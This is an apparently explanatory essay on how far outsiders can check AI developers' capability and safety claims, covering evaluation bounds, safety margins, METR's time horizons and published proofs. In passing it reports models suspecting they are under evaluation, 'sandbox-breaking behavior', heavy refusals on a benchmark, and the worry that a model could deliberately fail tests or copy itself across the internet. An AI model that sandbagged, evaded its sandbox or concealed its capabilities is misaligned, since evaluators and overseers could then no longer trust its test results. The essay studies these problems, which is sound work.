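# Conservative Bounds and Unreproducible Analyses in Claims About AI Capability

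## Capability claims and how far outsiders can check them

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can, or cannot, do a given kind of task under given conditions. Companies that build large models make such claims with every release. They use some to advertise, such as the claim that a new model finds more software bugs than the old one. Others are safety claims, which state that a model's capabilities or risks lie below a level of concern, for example that it could not design a new biological weapon or do the work of the company's own researchers. Companies usually make safety claims to justify using or releasing the model.

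Much of the evidence for claims about AI capability comes from tests that the developer ran itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

### How a test becomes a number

A capability evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a way of giving them to a model and a way of marking the answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a typical result. Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities in a benchmark of Anthropic's own.

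That percentage depends on the whole test set-up, not just the model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists the parts of that set-up. "The model" means an exact version, running on a particular provider's servers, with its safeguards on or off. The provider matters because two providers can serve nominally the same model with materially different abilities. The settings control details such as how long the model may reason before it answers. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and repeated attempts. The set-up also includes the tasks and a grader, which may be a simple program, a human expert or another language model working from a marking scheme.

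Two accurate scores for the same model can differ widely because they measure success over different numbers of attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on any one try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in five scores 20% on a single try and 89% if the evaluator gives it ten tries and counts the best.

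Evaluators also have to work to get a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. If they do too little, the test understates what the model can do. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will overstate it. The network's guidance therefore recommends using a handful of questions for exploration and some 70 to 80% for tuning, and leaving the remaining 20 to 30% untouched until the final run.

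### How a number becomes a claim about a threshold

A threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Developers present their arguments about thresholds in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model and reports the tests run on it. Developers publish risk reports periodically to argue how large the risks from their models are.

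The September 2026 system card shows that test scores can be only loosely tied to capability thresholds. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the mark of notable capability on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies, it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, while even the "low concern" level required all ten. Anthropic concluded from these mixed results that the model may cross CB-1, and "conservatively" treated it as if it had. Here "conservatively" means erring towards overstating the danger.

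The same document reports that, on a simulated influence campaign, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic reached a different verdict here, classifying the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too high on it for it to establish an upper limit on their abilities. For CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons, Anthropic based its decision largely on the model's weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgment and a shortage of new ideas.

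None of this is unreasonable, and Anthropic prints its reasons beside the scores, but outsiders are left with little to refute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the successor model's card, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 but complained that nobody had said what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. The complaint is fair, because if no score would have changed the conclusion, outsiders who rerun the test can check only the score, not the conclusion.

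In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between descriptive claims (the model scores X on a benchmark) and normative ones (the model is safe enough). They argue that higher stakes usually bring more disclosure, but that in AI safety the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible.

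### Five degrees of checkability

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model can find 70% of the security flaws in ordinary commercial software. It tests its new model on 100 programs, each with one planted flaw. The model finds 62 of the flaws, and the developer announces that the model is below the threshold.

In the best case an outsider can rerun the test. The developer publishes the programs, the scaffold, the grader and the settings, and anyone can call the same version of the model. A university group tries it and gets 60 one day and 63 the next. The result is then reproducible: an outsider with the released materials can obtain the same result within a stated tolerance. (There has to be some tolerance, since a model's answers vary between runs even with its randomness setting at zero.)

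Claims about the most capable models are hard for outsiders to check because the version on sale may differ from the version tested. Several of Anthropic's biology scores for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot that lacks the usual safeguards and is unavailable to ordinary customers. Outsiders who ran their own tests on Claude Fable 5 ran into the safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, the model refused about 35% of the tasks in one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 midway. The testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

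Suppose instead that the developer keeps the model and scaffold private but releases the 100 transcripts with their marks. An outsider can recompute the score of 62 and find correct answers that the grader marked wrong, but can't tell whether the developer left out other runs. If the developer ran the test five times and released only the lowest-scoring run, which is the convenient one for a safety claim, the released data would look the same.

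The developer might release only the model's output, here 62 descriptions of flaws. Any competent programmer can check whether each flaw is in the program. This can confirm that somebody or something found 62 flaws, but not how many attempts the model needed or how much help it had. For example, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 completed a laborious physics calculation "largely on its own". A physicist could check every line of such a calculation without learning whether the model had worked largely on its own. The output also doesn't support the safety claim in the example, because a list of 62 successes cannot show that there were no others.

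A developer can also allow a confidential review, in which selected outsiders examine its private evidence (the data, tools or reasoning it relies on but does not publish) and then publish their judgement. The reviewer of the flaw-finding test might write that the 62 is accurate and the scaffold was good. Everyone else has to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, and hope that the developer showed the reviewer everything that mattered. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in this way. METR later reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research. The material listed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

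Finally, the developer may simply state that the model is below the threshold, and the public must take its word.

Most published results are hard for outsiders to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 100,000 reported results covering 5,816 models and looked for the basic settings needed to rerun each test, such as the prompt template and the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outside reports gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports gave none. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. A score can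 be correct even if its settings are missing, but when two scores disagree, the missing settings prevent anyone from finding out why.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results in that card, because some headline scores depend on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public. The researchers found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about comparisons between models.

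Four organisations do much of the outside checking. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI systems work on their own and what risks follow. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, collects benchmark scores and combines them into a public index of model capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests new models, often before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced draft guidance in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

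### A reproducible test can still be a bad one

Even if everyone who reruns the flaw-finding test gets exactly 62, the safety claim could still be false. The threshold concerns ordinary commercial software, whose natural flaws may be easier to find than the planted flaws in the test. Also, if the 100 programs are a random sample of the relevant software, a score of 62 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 52% to about 71%. That range includes the 70% threshold, and rerunning the test on the same 100 programs will not narrow it.

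*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), defines the standard terms. Reproducibility is the ability to obtain consistent results from the same data, methods, code and conditions. Internal validity is the extent to which a result is true within the test setting rather than caused by a flaw in the method. External validity is the extent to which the result applies to behaviour outside that setting. It includes construct validity, which is roughly whether the test suits the claim it is used to support. The paper's example is Meta's safety testing of its Llama 3 model, which measured how readily the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users cheaply removing the safeguards through further training. An outsider could reproduce that test exactly without learning how the model behaves once its safeguards are removed.

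Anthropic has similar doubts about one of its own tests. It intends to drop the DNA-screening evaluation because the scores may not be a good indication of whether the designs would work biologically. The automatic grader may reject some workable approaches and pass some that would not produce a functioning virus. Results can also be distorted if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and every faithful rerun will reproduce that distortion. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model.

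A private test can be sound, and some tests are sound because they are private. Publishing the questions makes a test easier to rerun, but the questions can then end up in training data. Later models may score well because they have seen the answers, which may make the test worthless. NIST runs an evaluation programme on blind data for this reason, as described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

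### Why developers withhold evidence

Avoiding contamination is one legitimate reason for secrecy, for outside evaluators as much as for developers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own servers reveals the questions to the developer. They give this as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, not on the fully held-out set.

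Developers also withhold information to prevent misuse. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon almost unavoidably contains material about how to make one, and details of a model's safeguards help people get around them. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, since an internal scaffold or a training method may be worth a great deal to a competitor. Finally, they need to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The weights cost tens of millions of dollars or more to create, and a thief could run the model without restrictions.

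The same secrecy also serves less respectable purposes, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer has a commercial incentive to be vague about which version of a model it is discussing, because it could then submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one. Withholding details about training data can also protect a company from copyright claims. When a developer says evidence is too dangerous to release, outsiders usually can't check whether this is true, and the developer benefits if nobody finds a mistake.

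Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that evidence too sensitive to publish should go to confidential reviewers. If even this is impossible, they propose that the developer should narrow the claim to what the available evidence supports. The developer may instead be able to keep the claim and change the argument for it.

The developer with the 100 programs has private transcripts, the scaffold and a careful estimate of how much better the model might do with further elicitation. From these it concludes that the model would find fewer than 70% of the flaws. It could instead publish 1,000 new programs with flaws far more obvious than those in commercial software, let anyone run the model on them with generous tools and many attempts, and report that the model finds 65%. This argument is cruder because it deliberately overstates the model's ability and ignores most of what the developer knows.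 But if the model cannot reach 70% even under these conditions, outsiders can see why it should fall short on real software without relying on a private estimate. If the model had found 90% of the easy flaws, the public argument would have failed, though the private one might still have been correct.

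## Upper bounds, lower bounds and what makes them conservative

A model's capability is at least its lower bound and at most its upper bound. For the model that found 62 of 100 planted flaws, the bounds were about 52% and 71%. Someone advertising the model needs the lower bound, while someone trying to show that it falls short of the 70% threshold needs the upper bound.

A conservative estimate therefore errs in whichever direction makes the claim harder to support, so a conservative claim of achievement understates ability and a conservative safety claim overstates it. Suppose the developer allowed one try per program and counted every refusal as a failure. Both choices lower the score, which makes "the model finds at least half of the flaws" a cautious claim and "the model finds fewer than 70% of them" a rash one, although both rest on the same score of 62. It is easy to mistake a low score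 for a conservative basis for a safety claim, because a low score looks modest whoever reports it.

### What a run of failures rules out

Developers often base safety claims on rule-out tests, in which they take a model's failure at a task as a sign that it lacks a dangerous capability. If a model attempts such a task *n* times and never succeeds, its success rate *p* could still be above zero, since a model that succeeds one time in fifty will usually fail ten times in a row.

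If the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, statisticians reject any *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest rate that survives is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. After ten failures the exact bound is 26%. A developer needs about 300 failures to bring it down to 1%.

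Users can try more than once, though. Just as a 20% success rate per try gives an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries, a 1% rate gives a 63% chance in 100 tries.

| Failures in a row during the test | Highest success rate that the test leaves open | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
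| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

A tester who makes only as many attempts as an attacker will make has ruled out very little. To hold the attacker's chance of success to 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker. Few evaluators can afford that for tasks that take hours. The researchers behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated set of measurements, run each task six times. (The 63% does assume that the attacker can recognise a success. Somebody attacking a server soon knows whether the attack has worked, but somebody with 100 recipes for a pathogen would have to make and test them.)

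Repeated attempts at one task also give a tester less information than attempts at different tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. So if a model fails 30 times at each of ten tasks, the upper bound on the share of such tasks it can do is 26%, rather than the 1% that failures at 300 different tasks would give.

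Faulty tasks are a particular problem in rule-out tests. A task that nobody could pass lowers a model's score. That is harmless when a developer is claiming that the model is highly capable, but in a rule-out test it adds a failure that is not evidence about the model's ability. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, it removed 15 old ones and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat at or the scoring had errors.

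Even 6,000 failures at well-made tasks are evidence about *p* only for the prompts, tools and settings that the tester used, and *p* would be different with better prompts.

### Whether a failed test can show inability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability at all. Their argument goes roughly like this:

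1. When a model completes a task, evaluators know for certain that it can do that task, so success establishes a lower bound.
2. When a model fails, the cause may be the model, or it may be the way the evaluators prompted, equipped or trained it.
3. Evaluators have no principled method for telling whether they have got the best out of a model.
4. After the test, people may find further training, better scaffolds or new ways of interacting with the model that turn its failures into successes.
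5. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that barely fails at every component of a dangerous task might still acquire the missing skill.
6. A failed test is therefore not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent.

The main example is from CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common class of software flaw. Researchers on Project Naptime then built a better scaffold, with which the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. If the 5% had come from 100 independent trials, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval would have been about 11%. That bound would have been correct for the original set-up but badly misleading about what an attacker could do.

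The example is old and involves a model that needed a lot of help to act as an agent. Barnett and Thiergart thought later systems, trained to act as agents, might depend less on scaffolds, though they called this prediction very uncertain.

The argument is weakest in its step from "no principled method" to "no strong evidence". Nobody can prove that they have drawn out the best performance GPT-2 is capable of, yet hardly anyone worries that this early, weak OpenAI model will cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-2 as an example, and it set out a possible answer nine months before Barnett and Thiergart's paper.

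Clymer and colleagues describe an "inability argument", which is meant to show that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if its developer removed every restriction. A red team (people who look for ways to cause harm, as an attacker would) lists the strategies that users or the model itself might follow. It then designs safe "proxy tasks" so that a model that can't do them can't carry out the strategies either. For example, if the strategy is for the model to copy itself across the internet and earn money there, a proxy task might be to open an account on a crowd-work website without help. To bring out any hidden ability, the developer trains the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks and tests it again.

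If the model still fails, the developer can conclude that it cannot do the real task, provided that several other premises hold. The training must reliably bring out the model's abilities. The model must not pick up the missing skill later, during use. And the red team must be about as good as the attackers at finding dangerous strategies.

Clymer and colleagues accept that these premises may be false. The training may fail because there are too few demonstrations, or because the model would do the task differently from the humans who demonstrated it. The red team will miss some strategies and will probably not find the best scaffold. They therefore propose a safety margin, in which the developer shows that the model fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task, or at its components, so that only large mistakes in the other premises would matter. This margin makes an inability argument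 conservative. For example, GPT-2 might improve with tools that nobody has thought of yet, but it would have to improve enormously to do a dangerous task.

The two papers disagree less than it first appears. Barnett and Thiergart deny that failure is strong evidence on its own, and Clymer and colleagues do not rely on it alone. The papers still differ on whether anyone can say how much better elicitation could get. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart allow that this is possible in principle, since evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. Evaluators may have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, as long as nobody steals the model.

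They are much more pessimistic about a model that pursues its own aims, because it might use abilities that evaluators hadn't found, or fail tests deliberately. A wide margin doesn't protect against that, since a model that fails hard tasks on purpose can fail easy ones too. Training on demonstrations might expose deliberate failure, but only for skills that humans can demonstrate.

### How wide the margin has to be

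A margin has to cover whatever the test could have missed, and the gain from better elicitation is usually the hardest part to estimate. Project Naptime's scaffold multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by 14. If a developer with a 70% threshold used that factor to set its margin, even a score of 5% would be too high, because 14 times 5% is 70%.

Other software changes make much less difference. METR reran five models on the same tasks after moving from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. Its measure of ability fell by about 35% for GPT-4o, rose by about 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and moved less for the other three models, and some of the change was noise. The effect was probably smaller because Vivaria and Inspect are both general-purpose systems, whereas the Naptime researchers built their scaffold for finding and exploiting software flaws.

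A developer that has tried only general-purpose tools should therefore leave a very wide margin. It can defend a narrower margin if its specialists have built tools for the dangerous task and found that further effort no longer raises the score. Scores at several levels of effort would be convincing evidence, because outsiders could see whether the scores had levelled off.

The margin also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer can watch for progress in scaffolds and withdraw a model that has become dangerous, but only if nobody else has the weights. Once the weights are public, the margin has to cover every later improvement.

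Inability arguments also work only for a limited time. Clymer and colleagues rate them as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to scale badly because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities as well. If it did, there would be no margin left to demonstrate.

### The time horizon

Developers can track a margin only if they measure ability on a continuous scale. The best-known scale is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. It does not measure how long the model can work by itself, and models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

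To estimate it, METR's researchers pay skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and use the geometric mean of the successful times. Where they have no reliable times, they use estimates. They run the model on each task and fit a falling S-shaped curve to its results. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is

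*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 1, for instance, the 80% horizon is 12 × ¼, or three hours.

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The lower limit is a little under half the estimate, and the upper limit is more than five times the estimate. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours. The estimate would be less than a third of that threshold, but the developer couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it.

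The interval is lopsided because the suite contains many tasks that the model can do and few that it can't. Tasks at which the model succeeds about half the time influence the estimate most. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of the benchmark, Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, so its 98% success on 82 tasks under four minutes added almost nothing to the estimate.

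METR's data for Opus 4.6 included 19 software-engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. To calculate the confidence interval, METR's researchers repeatedly draw random samples from the task families, tasks and attempts and refit the curve. When a sample leaves out most of the tasks that the model failed, the curve declines little over the range of task lengths in the data, and it can cross 50% success far beyond the length of the longest task.

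Adding long tasks does help lower the upper limit. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the limit for the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only five of those 31 tasks and had estimated how long the rest would take them.

Choices in the analysis also change the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistaken penalty term in its curve-fitting, and the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. The earlier change of task suite had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, while their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.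 The trend across models is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, but a safety claim about a particular model depends on its horizon.

Whether such a choice is conservative depends on the claim. METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter and models weaker. This is cautious when the claim is about what models have achieved, but not when it is about safety. A co-author of METR's original paper defends the choice by saying that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, which would make models look stronger, because the people it hires know less about each task than somebody doing similar work in a regular job.

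In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed too small and biased a sample of people. He points out that a computer can mark every task, that no task involves working with others and that few penalize mistakes. These are good reasons to doubt that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of ordinary work. They are weaker objections to an upper bound, because a model that fails at tidy tasks will probably fail at untidy ones too.

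Margins on this scale can also overstate how far a model is from a threshold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten. A model with a 3-minute horizon has very little margin in practice below a 30-minute threshold, even though the threshold is ten times its horizon.

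The scale doesn't carry over between kinds of work either, so a bound in one field can't serve as a bound in another. The same co-author of METR's paper reports that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

### When models stop failing

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the organisation's enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The words "at least" present the figure as a lower bound. It still supported a claim that Mythos Preview was very capable, but it was no longer much use to a developer trying to show that the model's capabilities were limited.

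Other test suites have had the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The model came so close to saturating the test that its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that Mythos exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success level, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right, and this matters for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. It is much less reassuring about misuse, since an attacker who can try again doesn't need a model that succeeds 80% of the time. METR's co-author also explains that the curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement. Measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, by the same 3/*n*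 rule applied to failures instead of successes.

Evaluators can respond by writing harder tasks, but each round takes more work than the last. Suppose they want 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two human timings each. The timing alone takes 3,200 hours of specialist work, about a year and a half for one person, not counting failed attempts or task design. Several people can share the work, but models improve in the meantime. If horizons double every four months, a suite whose ceiling is four times the best model's horizon will last about eight months, and building it may take much of that time.

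Without a usable score, developers turn to other evidence. Anthropic had used a set of tests to rule out that earlier models could replace its junior researchers, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. The company then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully do such a job, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders cannot reproduce their judgement. Developers can also run experiments that measure how much AI helps real workers, though these can take months. None of these methods can yield a reassuring upper bound once a model has the dangerous capability.

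In November 2026, METR published new measurements on a suite with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The longer tasks make an upper bound possible again, but the figures for how long they take people are mostly estimates, so any error in those estimates carries over to the bound.

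METR also added tasks that call for judgement, where models still fail. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Such failures could support a claim that models can't yet replace researchers, but the tasks are few, and ten failures in ten attempts would still be consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. The margin also looks thin, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

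An open-ended task avoids the problem of full marks because it has no maximum score, so a better model would still score higher. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one such measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget above which a human becomes cheaper than an AI agent at improving something. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR stresses that its figure for human costs is very uncertain, and the results come from a single contest.

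Developers can also find failures in their own daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded by themselves at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. According to Faisal, Naam puts the horizon for real work at 80% success at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long.

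If Naam is right, METR's horizon is a poor guide to how much work AI can take over, but it errs on the safe side in a safety claim. The companies' own success rates err the other way, because they show what agents achieved in ordinary use, when nobody was necessarily trying to get the best out of them. This makes them better as lower bounds than as upper bounds. Outsiders also can't examine the tasks behind them.

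## Showing a capability by publishing what the model produced

OpenAI's internal success rates are a useful lower bound only to people who trust OpenAI. For some kinds of work, a developer can greatly reduce the need for trust by publishing what the model produced. If the result is hard to find but easy to check, like the combination to a safe, outsiders can verify it without access to the model, the scaffold or the test.

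Outsiders also have to judge whether the model could have obtained the published result in an easier way, such as by finding an existing answer. In October 2025, according to Live in the Future (2026), OpenAI's then vice-president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, replied within days that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Checking the solutions line by line would not have exposed this mistake. They were evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature well, which is a much smaller achievement than solving open problems.

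### From arithmetic to attacks that nobody can run

Outsiders can check some results by hand. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into equally many new ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse, so two different inputs never give the same output.

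Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the whole map. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, so the first number of the output is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. The determinant takes longer to check by hand, but a computer algebra program can compute it with a few lines of code. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the example with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

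The example was also hard to find. Tao notes that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Earlier solutions to the Erdős problems had gone unnoticed, but this problem was so famous that an earlier solution would almost certainly have been noticed.

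Most mathematical results are much longer. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns how many edges you may have to follow to get from one corner of a flat-sided shape to another, in any number of dimensions. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch first asked whether *n* − *d* edges are always enough for a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions. For a cube, this limit is 6 − 3 = 3, and opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010 Francisco Santos constructed a shape that exceeds the limit by 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether any polynomial in *n* and *d* would work as a limit, and in November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that none does.

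The proof is 57 pages long, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), but it has also passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. Four days after the preprint appeared, Kalai (2026) treated the question as settled in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

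People who rely on Lean must still check that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, warns that this often requires human experts. If the definition of a polytope in the Lean file accidentally included some other kind of object, Lean would certify a true theorem about the wrong thing. However, the experts only have to read the definitions and the statement, which are far shorter than the proof. Mistakes in the checking software are less of a concern because outsiders can check the proof with more than one program. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof of another conjecture passed three independently written checkers.

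Lean also checks only what somebody has translated into its language. Another OpenAI preprint from the same day determines how fast a computer can multiply large matrices, and Lean has checked part of that result. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers reading the preprint noticed a second important theorem, about the size of a circuit that can detect duplicates in a list. OpenAI had not highlighted this theorem, and the Lean file did not fully cover it.

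Anthropic's attack on HAWK is partly a demonstration that anyone can run and partly a mathematical argument. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in that lattice. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published code that, according to the cryptographer's commentary, recovers a key in a few hours from a weakened version that HAWK's designers had issued as a challenge.

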